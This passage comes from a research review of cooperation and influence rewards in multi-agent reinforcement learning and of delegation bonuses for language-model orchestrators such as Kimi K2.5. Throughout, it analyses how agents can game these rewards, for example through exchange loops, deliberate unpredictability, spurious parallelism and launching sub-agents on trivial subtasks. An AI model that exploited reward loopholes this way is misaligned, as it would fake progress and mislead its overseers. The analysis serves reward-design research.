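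A newer method makes this judgement at every step. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, use a learned model of the game to predict where teammates would end up after an agent's actual action and after alternatives. The agent earns more when these predictions differ more, but the program multiplies this reward by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on whether the step went well for the team. On three maps of the combat game StarCraft, the influence reward alone raised the win rate from 75.6% to 84.4%, and making it depend on how the step went raised the rate to 88.8%. Because the multiplier reflects how the whole team did, an agent can still earn a reward for pointless influence if a teammate happens to do something useful at the same moment.

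Another idea is to reward an agent for giving a teammate more choices, as opening the box did. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021) applies this idea to helpers that don't know their teammate's goal, but describes cases where maximising choice gives poor results. In larger groups, helping one member can hurt another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) studies assistants that reduce a bystander's options while serving their user.

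### Rewarding a likely follow-up

The influence reward in *Beyond Partner Diversity* looks for a particular response from teammates. The program calculates it in four steps:

1. It describes the kitchen by the positions of the cooks and objects and by what each cook is holding. It then picks the action that it expects to change this description most.
2. It checks whether each teammate takes that action within the next K steps. Sheng and Paleja used K = 4.
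3. It trains two predictors of whether the teammate will do so. One uses only the current observations, and the other also uses the first cook's action.
4. It pays the first cook for any rise in the predicted probability. If the probability falls, the payment is zero. With several teammates, it averages the payments.

In symbols, with ω for the first prediction and q for the second:

influence reward = average over teammates of max(q − ω, 0)

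Suppose cook A puts an onion on the counter. The predicted probability of a follow-up rises from 20% to 20.2% for cook B and falls slightly for cook C. B's increase counts as 0.002 and C's decrease counts as 0, so the average is 0.001. Sheng and Paleja multiply the average by 5, so A receives 0.005 points. The example is invented, but they report rewards of about this size.

The reward also shrinks as a habit forms. Suppose that A puts the onion down with probability p, and that B follows up with probability 0.6 if A does and 0.2 if A doesn't. An accurate predictor that can't see A's action gives 0.2 + 0.4p. The rise when A puts the onion down is therefore

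0.6 − (0.2 + 0.4p) = 0.4(1 − p)

The rise is 0.36 when A rarely puts the onion down (p = 0.1) and 0.04 when A nearly always does (p = 0.9). The influence reward therefore shrinks as A puts the onion down more often, without a preset schedule, and the task reward then has to keep A doing it.

This should also reduce the reward from exchange loops. Putting an onion down makes a pick-up more likely, so the first exchanges could earn the reward even if nobody makes soup. But once the loop is routine, the first predictor predicts it and the reward disappears. Agents could in principle keep getting the reward by staying unpredictable, since the average reward in this example, 0.4p(1 − p), is highest at p = 0.5.

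Sheng and Paleja describe the follow-ups as relevant to the task, but the formula doesn't check this. It selects the action that changes the kitchen most, which could be a step towards making soup or just moving onions around for no purpose. The game also uses the same "interact" command for picking things up, putting them down and filling dishes, so as the formula is written, a teammate who interacts with something unrelated within four steps would count as following up.

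What the description includes matters too. In a box-moving task, *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that agents rewarded for joint influence on every feature, including their own positions, had too little influence on the boxes.

Sheng and Paleja acknowledge that influence may not benefit the task, so they keep the influence reward small. Early in training, when deliveries are rare, even a few thousandths of a point can guide learning. Later, the reward for soup is much larger than the influence reward. However, they set the weight according to the usual size of the influence reward and do not cap that reward. A probability could in theory rise by 1, which would earn 5 points, more than the 3 points for putting an onion in a pot.

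### Results in kitchens and football

Sheng and Paleja trained teams with MAPPO, with and without the influence reward, in 14 combinations of kitchen and team size. Both groups also received the usual small rewards for steps such as putting an onion in a pot, so the comparison isolates the influence reward. Sheng and Paleja also trained teams by plain self-play. The table shows some of the average scores over 12 seeds.

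| Kitchen | Cooks | MAPPO | MAPPO with influence | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 2 | 191.2 | 222.7 | 112.8 |
| Pipeline | 3 | 105.1 | 155.5 | 119.1 |
| Pipeline | 4 | 97.8 | 112.0 | 88.1 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 2 | 530.2 | 542.4 | 596.0 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 3 | 176.7 | 195.6 | 188.3 |
| Forced Coordination | 4 | 282.0 | 314.4 | 348.3 |
| Coordination Ring | 3 | 206.6 | 213.5 | 262.5 |
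| Cramped Room | 3 | 388.1 | 432.0 | 504.3 |

The influence reward raised the MAPPO average in all 14 cases, by 1% to 48%. The largest gain, 50 points, was in three-cook Pipeline, where agents must complete a chain of handoffs before they earn anything. That difference is about 3.4 times its standard error, the typical size of a difference caused by chance variation between seeds. In two-cook Asymmetric Advantages, the 12-point difference is about 1.2 times its standard error and could easily be chance.

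Plain self-play scored higher than MAPPO with the influence reward in seven of the 14 cases. Most of these cases were in kitchens where cooks can make soup without a long chain of handoffs. The choice of training method can therefore matter more than the influence reward. Sheng and Paleja did not report results for self-play teams trained with the reward. Even in Pipeline, where the reward helped most, the three-cook teams scored less than half as much as the hand-written script.

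The gain also depended on K. In three-cook Pipeline, teams trained with K = 4 scored 31.7% more than those with K = 1, while teams with K = 7 scored 32.1% less than those with K = 4. If the K = 4 teams averaged 155.5, as in the table, the K = 7 teams averaged about 106, almost the same as with no influence reward. The differences were smaller in three-cook Asymmetric Advantages, where K = 4 scored 9.1% more than K = 1 and K = 7 scored 6.7% less than K = 4. One step is often too short for a teammate to walk to the counter. Within seven steps, a teammate may well take the action anyway, so it is harder to tell whether the first cook made a difference.

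MAGIC showed a similar pattern in StarCraft. Its teams won 82.5% of games when the program looked one step ahead, 88.8% with three steps and 68.2% with ten. The ten-step result was worse than having no influence reward. The cause was different in this case. MAGIC's predictions of future states became unreliable over long periods.

Sheng and Paleja also ran a small football test, with three attackers against three defenders and a goalkeeper. Over 10 episodes, the attackers scored 7 goals with the influence reward and 1 without it. Passes rose from 6.3% to 9.0% of their actions on the ball, and the time they held the ball without passing fell by 43%. Sheng and Paleja call the test preliminary and mention no repeated training runs, so the difference might come from one lucky or unlucky run. Still, the test shows that the same formula can work in a game without handoffs at a counter.

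### Reward programs written by a language model

A designer can also let a language model choose what to reward. Urgun and Gungor had the model write four candidate programs for each kitchen, then gave it the results and measurements of how the agents behaved, and it wrote four more. They selected programs by task reward alone.

| Kitchen | Delivery reward only | Best program, first round | Best program, second round |
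|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 148 | 180 | 188 |
| Forced Coordination | 32 | 55 | 103 |
| Coordination Ring | 13 | 102 | 153 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 231 | 322 | 381 |

The baseline team's score of 13 for Coordination Ring is probably a mistake. The team averaged 0.15 deliveries per round, which would earn 3 points, and every other score in the table matches its number of deliveries.

These gains do not show that rewarding cooperation helped, because the baseline agents received no reward until they delivered a soup. Ordinary rewards for steps in making soup also make exploration easier, as Sheng and Paleja note about the ones they used. In Coordination Ring, Urgun and Gungor's baseline team made 11.3 invalid deliveries per round, compared with 0.85 for the team trained with the best program. The baseline agents were reaching the serving area but had not learned to bring a valid soup,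 which is partly a failure to learn cooking rather than teamwork.

Picking the best of several programs also favours lucky training runs, which inflates the gain by an unknown amount. The published margins of error don't measure this effect, because they cover only how a trained team's scores varied between test rounds.

Urgun and Gungor measured cooperation by the mutual information between the agents' actions, divided by a measure of how varied each agent's actions were so that it lies between 0 and 1. This score rose in all four kitchens, so the agents' actions became more statistically dependent. But two cooks' actions can be related without either influencing the other, for example if both start walking when a soup is ready. Jaques and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing alternative actions in the same situation, whereas Urgun and Gungor's formula pools all time steps. If the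 formula compares only simultaneous actions, it could also miss a handoff in which the second cook picks up the onion several steps later.

*GARDEN* (Urgun, 2026) used a stronger baseline. In addition to the delivery reward, the comparison teams earned 3 points for putting an ingredient in a pot, 3 for picking up a needed dish and 5 for taking out a cooked soup. A language model developed one reward program on three kitchens, and Urgun then used that program unchanged to train new teams in two kitchens the model had not seen. Over 10 seeds, these teams earned 58.2% more delivery reward than the baseline teams in Forced Coordination and 52.5% more in Counter Circuit. The program therefore did more than make up for missing cooking rewards. Both groups kept their extra rewards at full weight throughout training, but the software's standard settings fade the baseline's extra rewards, which might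 have changed its score.

GARDEN doesn't test a reward for cooperation on its own. Its language model analysed eight recorded rounds from Bottleneck, one of the three kitchens used for development, and found that the cooks never used the second pot. A revised draft combined better route planning, partly shared credit for production and rewards that depended on what the kitchen needed. Deliveries rose from nine to twelve per round, but Urgun does not identify which change was responsible. Researchers could test whether the terms that reward one cook for helping another contributed by removing only those terms, retraining the teams and checking whether the score falls.

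*LLM-ALSO* (2026) also has the language model revise the rewards during training as the team's learning problems change. This would make it even harder to credit a gain to any one reward term.

### How the options compare

| Reward | What it measures | What people must design | Effect on task score | Ways to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handoff bonus | A drop followed by a pick-up | The event, time window and size of the bonus | 54% and 39% lower in two kitchens | Exchange loops |
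| Bonus for constructive interdependence | Handoffs whose object ends up in the finished task | Facts, effects of actions, goals and size of the bonus | No visible change | Needless relays |
| Influence reward, Sheng and Paleja | Rise in the chance of a teammate's follow-up | Description of the kitchen, K and weight | 1% to 48% higher in 14 cases | Pointless activity, or staying unpredictable |
| Influence reward, Yu and colleagues | Change in teammates' predicted futures when a step goes well | Teammate features, number of steps, check on task progress and weight | Win rate of 88.8%, up from 75.6% | Pointless influence while a teammate does well |
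| Program written by a language model | Whatever the program specifies | Task description, access to game data and rule for choosing a program | 58% and 53% higher than with default rewards in two kitchens | Loopholes that don't lower the score used to choose a program |

These rewards can't be ranked by their effects on task score, because the experiments used different baselines, games and training methods. There is better evidence that influence rewards raise the score than that either handoff bonus does, but none of these experiments tested an influence reward and a constructive bonus on the same teams.

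The best choice also depends on how clearly a designer can describe cooperation. In Forced Coordination, every soup needs objects to cross the counter and reach the goal, so the facts for a constructive bonus are easy to write. In football, a useful response might be a short pass, a shot or a run into space, and an influence reward does not require the designer to list them all. If the designer cares only about the score, a program chosen by task reward may be enough. But where one cook can make soup alone, selecting by task reward could favour a program that teaches the cooks to work separately.

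## Does cooperation learned under a bonus carry over to new partners?

No one appears to have published a test of whether agents trained with an interdependence bonus cooperate with partners they have never met. Biswas and colleagues only suggest that the bonus could help. Experiments with other extra rewards give some reason for doubt. In one, agents trained with a reward for coordination performed perfectly with their training partners but at chance level with strangers.

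### Private routines

Suppose two cooks in Counter Circuit earn a bonus for each onion they pass over the central counter. They might settle on the left end, with one cook always supplying onions and the other waiting there. Another pair, trained separately, might settle on the right end. Both pairs collect every bonus. But if they swap partners, a cook who leaves onions on the left might be matched with one who waits on the right. Or two cooks who both learned to wait might be matched, and no onion would reach the counter. The bonus is the same wherever the handoff takes place and whoever waits, so it gives separate pairs no reason to choose the same routine.

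A cook with such a routine can do worse with a stranger than a cook who never learned to pass. In the kitchen payoff table, a completed pass earns 10, an ignored pass earns 0, and working alone next to a waiting partner earns 6. If the counter has four sections and the stranger watches one of them at random, a pass succeeds a quarter of the time. Passing therefore earns 2.5 on average, less than half as much as working alone.

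The bonus could also help if it teaches agents a general skill rather than only one fixed routine. FCP and HSP agents accepted none of the scripted cook's onions, so an agent that had learned to use onions wherever they lay would probably have done better.

*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates private routines with a signalling game. In each of 16 rounds, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and takes one of four actions. Bob sees the action and guesses the number, gaining 1 point if right and losing 1 if wrong. Either player can also bail out for 0 points. A pair that trains together can settle on any of the 24 codes that match each number to a different action, and each code earns all 16 points. If Bob keeps using his old code with a new Alice whose code is unrelated, he guesses right a quarter of the time on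 average and scores 16 × (1/4 − 3/4) = −8.

Bob learns the true number after every round, so it could use this to work out the new code and lose only a few points. But when Ni and colleagues trained a single Bob with many different Alices, it struggled to adapt as the number of Alices grew and settled on one fixed way of playing. They had more success with a Bob that estimated which kind of Alice it had met and chose a policy trained for that kind. In Overcooked, their version of this method matched or beat a single all-purpose agent in six of seven kitchens, with partners that were new to the agents and had trained with different extra rewards.

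### Cross-play

Researchers usually look for private routines with cross-play, in which they pair agents from separate training runs. In a two-player game, they swap the members of teams A and B and average the two results:

cross-play score = ½ × (score of A's first agent with B's second + score of B's first agent with A's second)

The difference between the average self-play score and the average cross-play score shows how much the agents depend on habits from their own training run. A small difference does not by itself show that cooperation carries over to new partners, because the difference is also small when agents do equally badly with everyone.

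The training runs in a cross-play test often differ only in their seeds. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) checked whether this makes the test too easy in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*. They wrote 22 technically different versions of other-play, a training method that prevents agents from relying on arbitrary labels, and kept the 11 that produced competent players. In a cooperative card game called Yokai, agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from another. Varying only the seed was therefore a good enough test of that method in that game.

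Partners from a different training method can be harder to work with. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) tested agents with unfamiliar partners, some produced by the same method as their practice partners and some by other methods. Agents that had practised with FCP partners scored 47.6 points lower with partners from other methods. Agents that had practised with slow, inconsistent partners scored higher with partners from other methods (266.6, up from 203.4), though this may be partly because those partners were more capable.

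*Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) argues that pairing agents trained from different random seeds is not a rigorous enough test, because agents with the same design may share implicit knowledge about each other. It describes a stricter test with 40 partners from four ordinary self-play methods.

Test results for a teaming bonus depend heavily on the choice of partner. If every agent in a cross-play test trained with the bonus, they have all learned to use handoffs, even if they learned to make them in different places. A partner trained on task reward alone may never pass or receive anything.

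### Conflicting routines or unfamiliar situations

Two agents may score poorly in cross-play because they get into situations that neither has seen, even if their routines don't conflict. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) argue that unfamiliar situations explain most failures with new partners in the original Overcooked kitchens. When people played with trained agents and left plates on several counters, some agents stood in a corner or repeatedly picked up and put down the same onion, although they had learned every step needed to make more soup.

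To test this explanation, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents by ordinary self-play and ten with a wider range of starting states. For the second group, they let the agents play with each other, saved every tenth state and started later training rounds from those states. Each agent still trained only with copies of itself, so two agents could not learn a shared routine by practising together.

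| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play | Ordinary cross-play | Self-play with added starts | Cross-play with added starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In Forced Coordination, the added starts almost removed the difference between self-play and cross-play scores. In Counter Circuit, the cross-play score rose from 36% to 76% of the self-play score, and no pair failed completely any more. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original kitchens are a poor test of coordination with new partners.

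The result is less conclusive for Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, where differences of 71 and 44 points remained. The added states also came from games between the same ten agents later used in the cross-play test, so the agents had practised in the kinds of situations their future partners would create. This is a good way to find out whether unfamiliar situations cause the failures, but it doesn't show how the agents would do with a partner from outside the group.

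The two explanations lead to different expectations for a bonus. If a cook ignores an onion only because it lies on an unfamiliar part of the counter, practice with onions in many places should help. A bonus could provide some of that practice because it gets agents to put more onions on counters, but not if they always use the same section. If each cook is waiting for the other to supply onions, one of them has to change roles. Familiarity with the situation may help a cook notice the problem, but it doesn't determine which cook should switch.

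Gessler and colleagues also designed kitchens where only one cook can see which recipe to make, so knowing more situations isn't enough. Agents trained in self-play developed codes that a new partner couldn't read, such as putting a certain ingredient on the middle counter. In a layout called Test Time Simple, where wrong deliveries lose points, agents with added starts scored 161 in self-play but −55 in cross-play. Without the added starts, their cross-play score was −81.

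### A coordination reward that failed with strangers

The closest published result to a test of a teaming bonus with new partners concerns joint attention, where two agents focus on the same thing. In 2021, Lee and colleagues proposed an extra reward that increases as the agents' attention matches more closely. An agent's attention is a map of how much weight its neural network gives to each part of the image it sees. Like a teaming bonus, this reward is weighted and added to the task reward, and it had improved performance in self-play.

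Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, tested this in a game where two agents must choose the same card out of five. The agents have seven steps to point at cards before each chooses privately. With Lee and colleagues' reward, agents that had trained together always chose the same card, but agents from separate training runs matched only about one time in five, no better than chance. Changing the reward's weight over a thousandfold range made no difference. Ordinary self-play gave the same result.

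In this card game, agents earn the bonus for attending to the same place, whether or not a stranger would choose that place. One pair can learn to look at the green card and pick it, while another learns to use the purple one. A bonus for handoffs also leaves the choice of routine open. But the card game is an extreme case, because no card is better than another. In a kitchen, one section of counter may be closest to both the onions and the pot, so separate pairs might find it independently. A cook can also see an onion that a new partner has left in the wrong place and go and get it.

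Benintendi and colleagues then developed their own method, MATE (Mutual Attention for zero-shot TEaming), which uses attention as a signal during the game:

1. Each agent sees where its partner was attending one step earlier.
2. Training encourages the agent to attend to the useful objects that its partner will attend to next.
3. Other-play shuffles colours and positions separately for each agent, so a habit such as "always pick green" no longer works.

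MATE agents chose the same card 87.2% of the time in self-play and 82.3% in cross-play. All three parts were necessary. Without the shuffling, for example, agents again matched perfectly in self-play but only at chance level in cross-play.

In an OvercookedV2 kitchen where one cook has to infer the recipe from the other's behaviour, MATE agents scored 132.2 in cross-play, compared with 116.8 for other-play and 104.2 for ordinary self-play. The lead over other-play is about 1.4 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. The two cooks' fields of view overlapped for about 262 of the 400 steps, which limited how much the signal could help. MATE needs a partner whose attention the agent can read. The test partners came from separate training runs but used the same method, and Benintendi and colleagues did not test the agents with people.

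### Practising with partners that have different rewards

A designer can discourage private routines by giving the practice partners different incentives. In *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings*, Powell, Yu and Tokekar (2026) studied partners that all aimed to deliver food but had trained with different extra rewards. These rewards were for putting an ingredient in a pot, picking up a dish, picking up soup, and being near the dish dispenser, a pot or soup. Each reward had a weight between 0 and 10, and the researchers chose the test partners' weights at random.

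They started with TrajeDi, a method that trains a varied population of partners and one agent to play with all of them. They compared this agent with ensembles, in which several such agents vote on every move. In one ensemble, all the agents had trained with the same weights. In the others, each agent came from a population with its own set of weights. The researchers tried several ways of choosing the ten sets. The table gives the average reward for deliveries with the unfamiliar partners.

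| Kitchen | Single agent | Ensemble, same weights | Ensemble, random weights | Ensemble, evenly spread weights | Ensemble, weights chosen by a network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random3 | 20.6 | 67.4 | 85.6 | 131.4 | 123.2 |
| Random0_Medium | 15.0 | 36.2 | 49.3 | 58.7 | 59.3 |
| Unident_S | 22.5 | 35.8 | 54.2 | 69.7 | 78.5 |

In Random3, the best ensemble scored 110.8 points more than the single agent. An ensemble whose members all had the same weights gained 46.8 points, so voting alone accounts for 42% of the improvement. In the other two kitchens, voting accounts for 49% and 28% of the gain with evenly spread weights.

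The remaining gain may not come entirely from variety either. For the last column, a small neural network chose weights that it predicted would lead to many deliveries. Those ten sets of weights were the least varied, yet they gave the best result in two kitchens, so some of the improvement probably came from weights that made the agents better at cooking. Random weights, which were not selected for performance, show the effect of variety more clearly. They raised the score by 27% to 51% over the ensemble with identical weights.

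None of the extra rewards was a teaming bonus, since a cook could earn each of them alone. The results still suggest a way to train with one, though Powell, Yu and Tokekar did not test it. A designer could use a different α for each practice partner, including α = 0 for some. The agent would then practice with cooks who pass constantly, occasionally or never.

In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) also change the partners' incentives, but with a penalty instead of a reward. Their training program penalises the practice partners for getting close to a chosen state of the game. A partner that has to avoid part of the usual route, for example, must find another way to make soup. The main agent practises with these partners and with copies of itself, and learns from task reward alone. As training goes on, the program less often chooses states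 that are essential to the task, such as picking up a plate.

A simple game shows why this might help. Four agents start in the middle of a grid and must each reach a different one of four goals, which they can divide among themselves in 24 ways. Agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 990 with their own team but 77 with agents from other runs. Agents trained with blocked states scored 982 with their own team and 957 with agents from other runs.

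The table gives cross-play scores in Overcooked, with ten seeds per method.

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play | Best of the other methods | Blocked states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 107 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 41 | 175 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 187 | 227 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 10 | 140 | 160 |

When Kang and colleagues removed the penalised partners in Counter Circuit, the cross-play score fell from 168 to 38. Removing the copies of the main agent instead lowered it to 69, so the agent needed practice with both. They tuned their own method for each game but ran the earlier methods from published code, which may have favoured the new method somewhat.

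Forty people also played 60-second rounds with the agents. Agents trained with blocked states had the highest average score in all five kitchens and the fewest collisions per delivery.

These scores aren't comparable with those from OvercookedV2. In cross-play on the Forced Coordination layout, ordinary self-play agents scored 10 here and 138 in OvercookedV2, so differences in the software or training must have a large effect.

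State blocking suggests another use for a teaming bonus. A designer could give the bonus only to some of the practice partners and train the main agent on task reward. The main agent would learn to accept onions from a partner because that brought in more soup. It would have no reason to make needless relays, although the partners given the bonus might.

### Language models and people as partners

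Influence rewards, which reward an agent for making a teammate's useful follow-up more likely, are the only alternative to a handoff bonus covered so far whose developers tested the resulting agents with both language models and people. In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja built the influence reward into a larger training method with three stages:

1. They trained five different teams with the influence reward and a bonus for varied behaviour.
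2. They trained a predictor to recognise which of the five teams the current play most resembles.
3. They trained the final agent with partners from those teams, and gave it an extra steering reward when play came to resemble the better teams more closely.

For the steering reward, the program gives each team a quality score between 0 and 1 and averages these scores, weighted by how closely the current play resembles each team. Suppose that play resembles a team of quality 0.5 with probability 60% and a team of quality 1 with probability 40%, which gives an average of 0.70. If the probabilities are 58% and 42% ten steps later, the average rises to 0.71. The program multiplies this rise of 0.01 by 0.5, so the agent earns 0.005 points. A fall in the average is not penalized, so in principle an agent could collect the reward repeatedly by letting play get worse and then improving it.

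The first partners were copies of GPT-5-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, and chose one move at a time. Sheng and Paleja instructed them to be agreeable, extraverted or neurotic. The agreeable partner was supposed to help with handoffs, while the neurotic one avoided uncertain handoffs and hesitated before taking the initiative. The table gives the average score across 18 settings, which covered every combination of three personalities, three kitchens and teams of two or three.

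| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sheng and Paleja's full method | 186.9 |
| GAMMA | 158.6 |
| MEP | 133.7 |
| FCP | 110.6 |

GAMMA uses a generative model to produce varied practice partners. The full method did better than FCP in all 18 settings and better than MEP in 13 of them. Its largest gains over MEP were in Pipeline, where it scored 107% more in teams of two and 76% more in teams of three.

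Sheng and Paleja then recruited 30 people. Ten played individually with one agent at a time, and the other 20 formed pairs that did the same. Every person or pair played in three kitchens with agents from the full method, MEP and GAMMA. The players could not talk to each other, and the game waited for everyone to choose a move before continuing, which removed the time pressure of normal Overcooked.

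The full method had a statistically significant advantage in two of the six combinations of kitchen and team size.

| Kitchen and team | Full method | MEP | GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, one person and one agent | 251.4 | 217.0 | 173.7 |
| Forced Coordination, two people and one agent | 479.1 | 435.1 | 423.0 |

The comparison with GAMMA in Pipeline is the strongest. Its corrected p-value of 0.0039 is the lowest possible in an exact two-sided test with ten participants and two comparisons. That would mean all ten scored higher with the full method. The other three p-values lie between 0.035 and 0.039, close to the usual limit of 0.05. With only ten people or pairs per condition, the study could have missed real differences in the remaining kitchens. The participants still trusted human teammates more than any of the agents.

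These results do not show how much the influence reward contributed. The full method also had the predictor and the steering reward, which MEP and GAMMA lacked, and any of the three could explain the advantage. When Sheng and Paleja tested the influence reward separately, the agents played only with the teammates they had trained with. To measure the reward's effect with new partners, the researchers would need to train the first five teams without it, keep everything else the same and repeat the partner tests.

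### How to test a teaming bonus with strangers

To test directly whether cooperation carries over, researchers could train agents with and without the bonus, using several seeds for each, and then pair both groups with the same unfamiliar partners. The test would need a range of partners, because different partners would reveal different problems.

| Partner | Likely cause if bonus-trained agents do worse than the others |
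|---|---|
| Bonus-trained agent from another seed | The agents have conflicting private routines |
| Agent trained on task reward alone | The agent wastes time on passes that its partner ignores |
| Scripted cook who keeps offering onions | The agent accepts onions only in its own routine |
| People | The agent cannot follow a partner who changes plans |

The test should measure both task reward and cooperation, and count handoffs from the tested agent separately from handoffs to it. Otherwise, a flexible partner could make an unresponsive agent look cooperative, as probably happened with the FCP agents in Biswas and colleagues' user study.

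If bonus-trained agents did badly with partners trained from other seeds, researchers could use the method of Gessler and colleagues to retrain them from a wider range of starting states. These states should come from agents not used in the final test. If the cross-play score then rose close to the self-play score, the agents had mainly lacked experience of unfamiliar situations. If it stayed low, conflicting routines would be the more likely cause, and varying the partners' bonuses would be worth trying next.

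## Are teaming bonuses used to train teams of language models?

At least one company, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has used a teaming bonus. It trained its model Kimi K2.5 with a reward for starting sub-agents, which are extra copies of a model that each work on part of a task. Researchers have also rewarded language models for influencing each other's reasoning and for correcting each other in discussions. Only a few of these experiments isolate the effect of the bonus.

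### How these teams differ from two cooks

Overcooked always has two cooks, who may or may not use each other's work, but a language model often decides whether to have teammates. One copy of the model, the orchestrator, can do the whole job itself or write instructions for sub-agents and combine their reports. In other systems, two copies take turns on a problem, or several models answer separately and then discuss their answers. The agents often share one underlying model and differ only in their instructions.

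A needless sub-agent also wastes more than the few steps lost to a needless handoff, because it may run dozens of searches and generate thousands of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. But a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and each sub-agent starts with an empty one, so a team can read more than a single agent could.

### A reward for starting sub-agents

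The technical report, Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), gives the orchestrator's reward as

reward = λ₁ × parallel reward + λ₂ × finish rate + task reward

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ play the same role as α. The parallel reward is given for starting sub-agents and is meant to prevent serial collapse, in which the orchestrator settles into doing everything itself. This resembles the trap in the kitchen payoff table, since an orchestrator that divides work badly will do better alone. But Kimi's sub-agents are frozen copies, so they can't make the trap worse by learning new habits.

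The finish rate rewards subtasks that the sub-agents complete. Otherwise, the orchestrator could collect the parallel reward by starting many sub-agents without dividing the work sensibly, which Kimi Team call spurious parallelism. They reduce the weights of both rewards to zero during training, but do not give the starting weights in their account of the reward.

Two other parts of the training also favour delegation. Many of the training tasks are hard for one agent to finish within its step limit, and when sub-agents work at the same time, only the slowest one's steps count towards that limit. Parallel work and accuracy both rose during training, but any of these pressures could explain the rise in parallel work.

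The table shows how the finished model performed. BrowseComp consists of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, and WideSearch requires collecting many pieces of information.

| Test | K2.5 alone | K2.5 with sub-agents |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own test | 41.6 | 58.3 |

On WideSearch, the team also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster. But the bonus's own effect is unknown, because these results compare a team with a single agent rather than teams trained with and without the bonus. Even the benefit of having a team is uncertain on BrowseComp. A single K2.5 agent that discarded its accumulated history when its context filled up scored 74.9, a gain of 14.3 points, compared with the team's gain of 17.8.

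It is unclear how many other companies do this. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveyed the field up to May 2026 and found Kimi to be the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code also run agents in parallel, but the companies' public documents do not show whether they train models specifically to coordinate.

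### Rewarding the number of sub-agents or their success rate

Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, tested two forms of a delegation bonus. Their agents can start sub-agents, which can start sub-agents of their own. Each agent earns

reward = own success + λ × share of its sub-agents that succeed

They compared this with a bonus for the number of successful sub-agents, using λ = 0.4 for both. They tested both bonuses in TextCraft-Synth, a crafting game in which agents make items from ingredients that they may have to craft first. Agents rewarded for the number of successful sub-agents started more and more of them on easy, unnecessary subtasks. Each training step took longer, and the success rate fell sharply after step 40 of 50. Training stayed stable when the bonus was for the share of sub-agents that succeeded.

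The formulas explain the difference. In this table, each success counts as 1.

| What the agent does | Reward with share bonus | Reward with number bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the task alone | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Solves it with two successful sub-agents | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Solves it and starts 20 sub-agents on trivial subtasks | 1.4 | 9.0 |
| Fails, but its 20 sub-agents finish trivial subtasks | 0.4 | 8.0 |

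With the number bonus, failing with 20 sub-agents earns eight times as much as solving the task alone. The share bonus removes the incentive to start many sub-agents, but an agent that could solve the task alone still earns 0.4 more if it gives one trivial subtask to one sub-agent. Kimi's finish-rate bonus may have a similar weakness, since an agent could raise its finish rate by assigning easy subtasks, although fading out the bonus removes that incentive by the end of training.

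Gandhi and colleagues used the share bonus in only one of their three main experiments, on Oolong-Real, which asks questions about very long game transcripts. They set λ to zero in the other two, TextCraft-Synth and DeepDive. The untrained model already delegated well enough to solve a few TextCraft-Synth tasks. DeepDive requires chains of web searches. Steps and times in the table are averages over tasks on which both systems had some success.

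| Test | λ | Score: alone / team | Steps: alone / team | Seconds: alone / team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft-Synth, larger context window | 0 | 0.73 / 0.96 | 54 / 115 | 35.7 / 19.8 |
| Oolong-Real | 0.4 | 0.20 / 0.32 | 7.1 / 61.5 | 12.6 / 175.4 |
| DeepDive | 0 | 0.24 / 0.40 | 5.2 / 121.2 | 13.3 / 233.0 |

The Oolong-Real experiment again compares a team with a single agent, so it doesn't show what the bonus added. The other two experiments show that agents can learn to delegate without a teaming bonus, though it helped that each sub-agent earned a reward for its own subtask. When Gandhi and colleagues gave sub-agents the main agent's reward instead, success on TextCraft-Synth fell from 89% to 79%.

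The TextCraft-Synth agents trained only on problems of medium difficulty, yet teams solved 88% of the hard ones, compared with 20% for a single agent. Since λ was zero, a delegation bonus cannot explain this result.

### What needless teamwork costs

Delegation saved time in TextCraft-Synth because 83.9% of the sub-agents ran at the same time as others. In DeepDive, where each search depends on the one before, only 1.6% overlapped, and the team took about 18 times as long as the single agent.

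Time and computation also don't always rise and fall together. Kimi Team limit critical steps, which count the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent in each parallel group. Suppose an orchestrator uses one step to start three sub-agents that need 4, 6 and 11 steps. The total is 22 steps, but only 12 are critical. If the orchestrator instead gives each sub-agent 7 steps of work, the total stays at 22 and the critical steps fall to 8. If it then adds a useless fourth sub-agent that takes 5 steps, the total rises to 27 but the critical steps stay at 8. A limit on critical steps therefore encourages an even division of work, but doesn't discourage useless sub-agents that finish before the slowest one.

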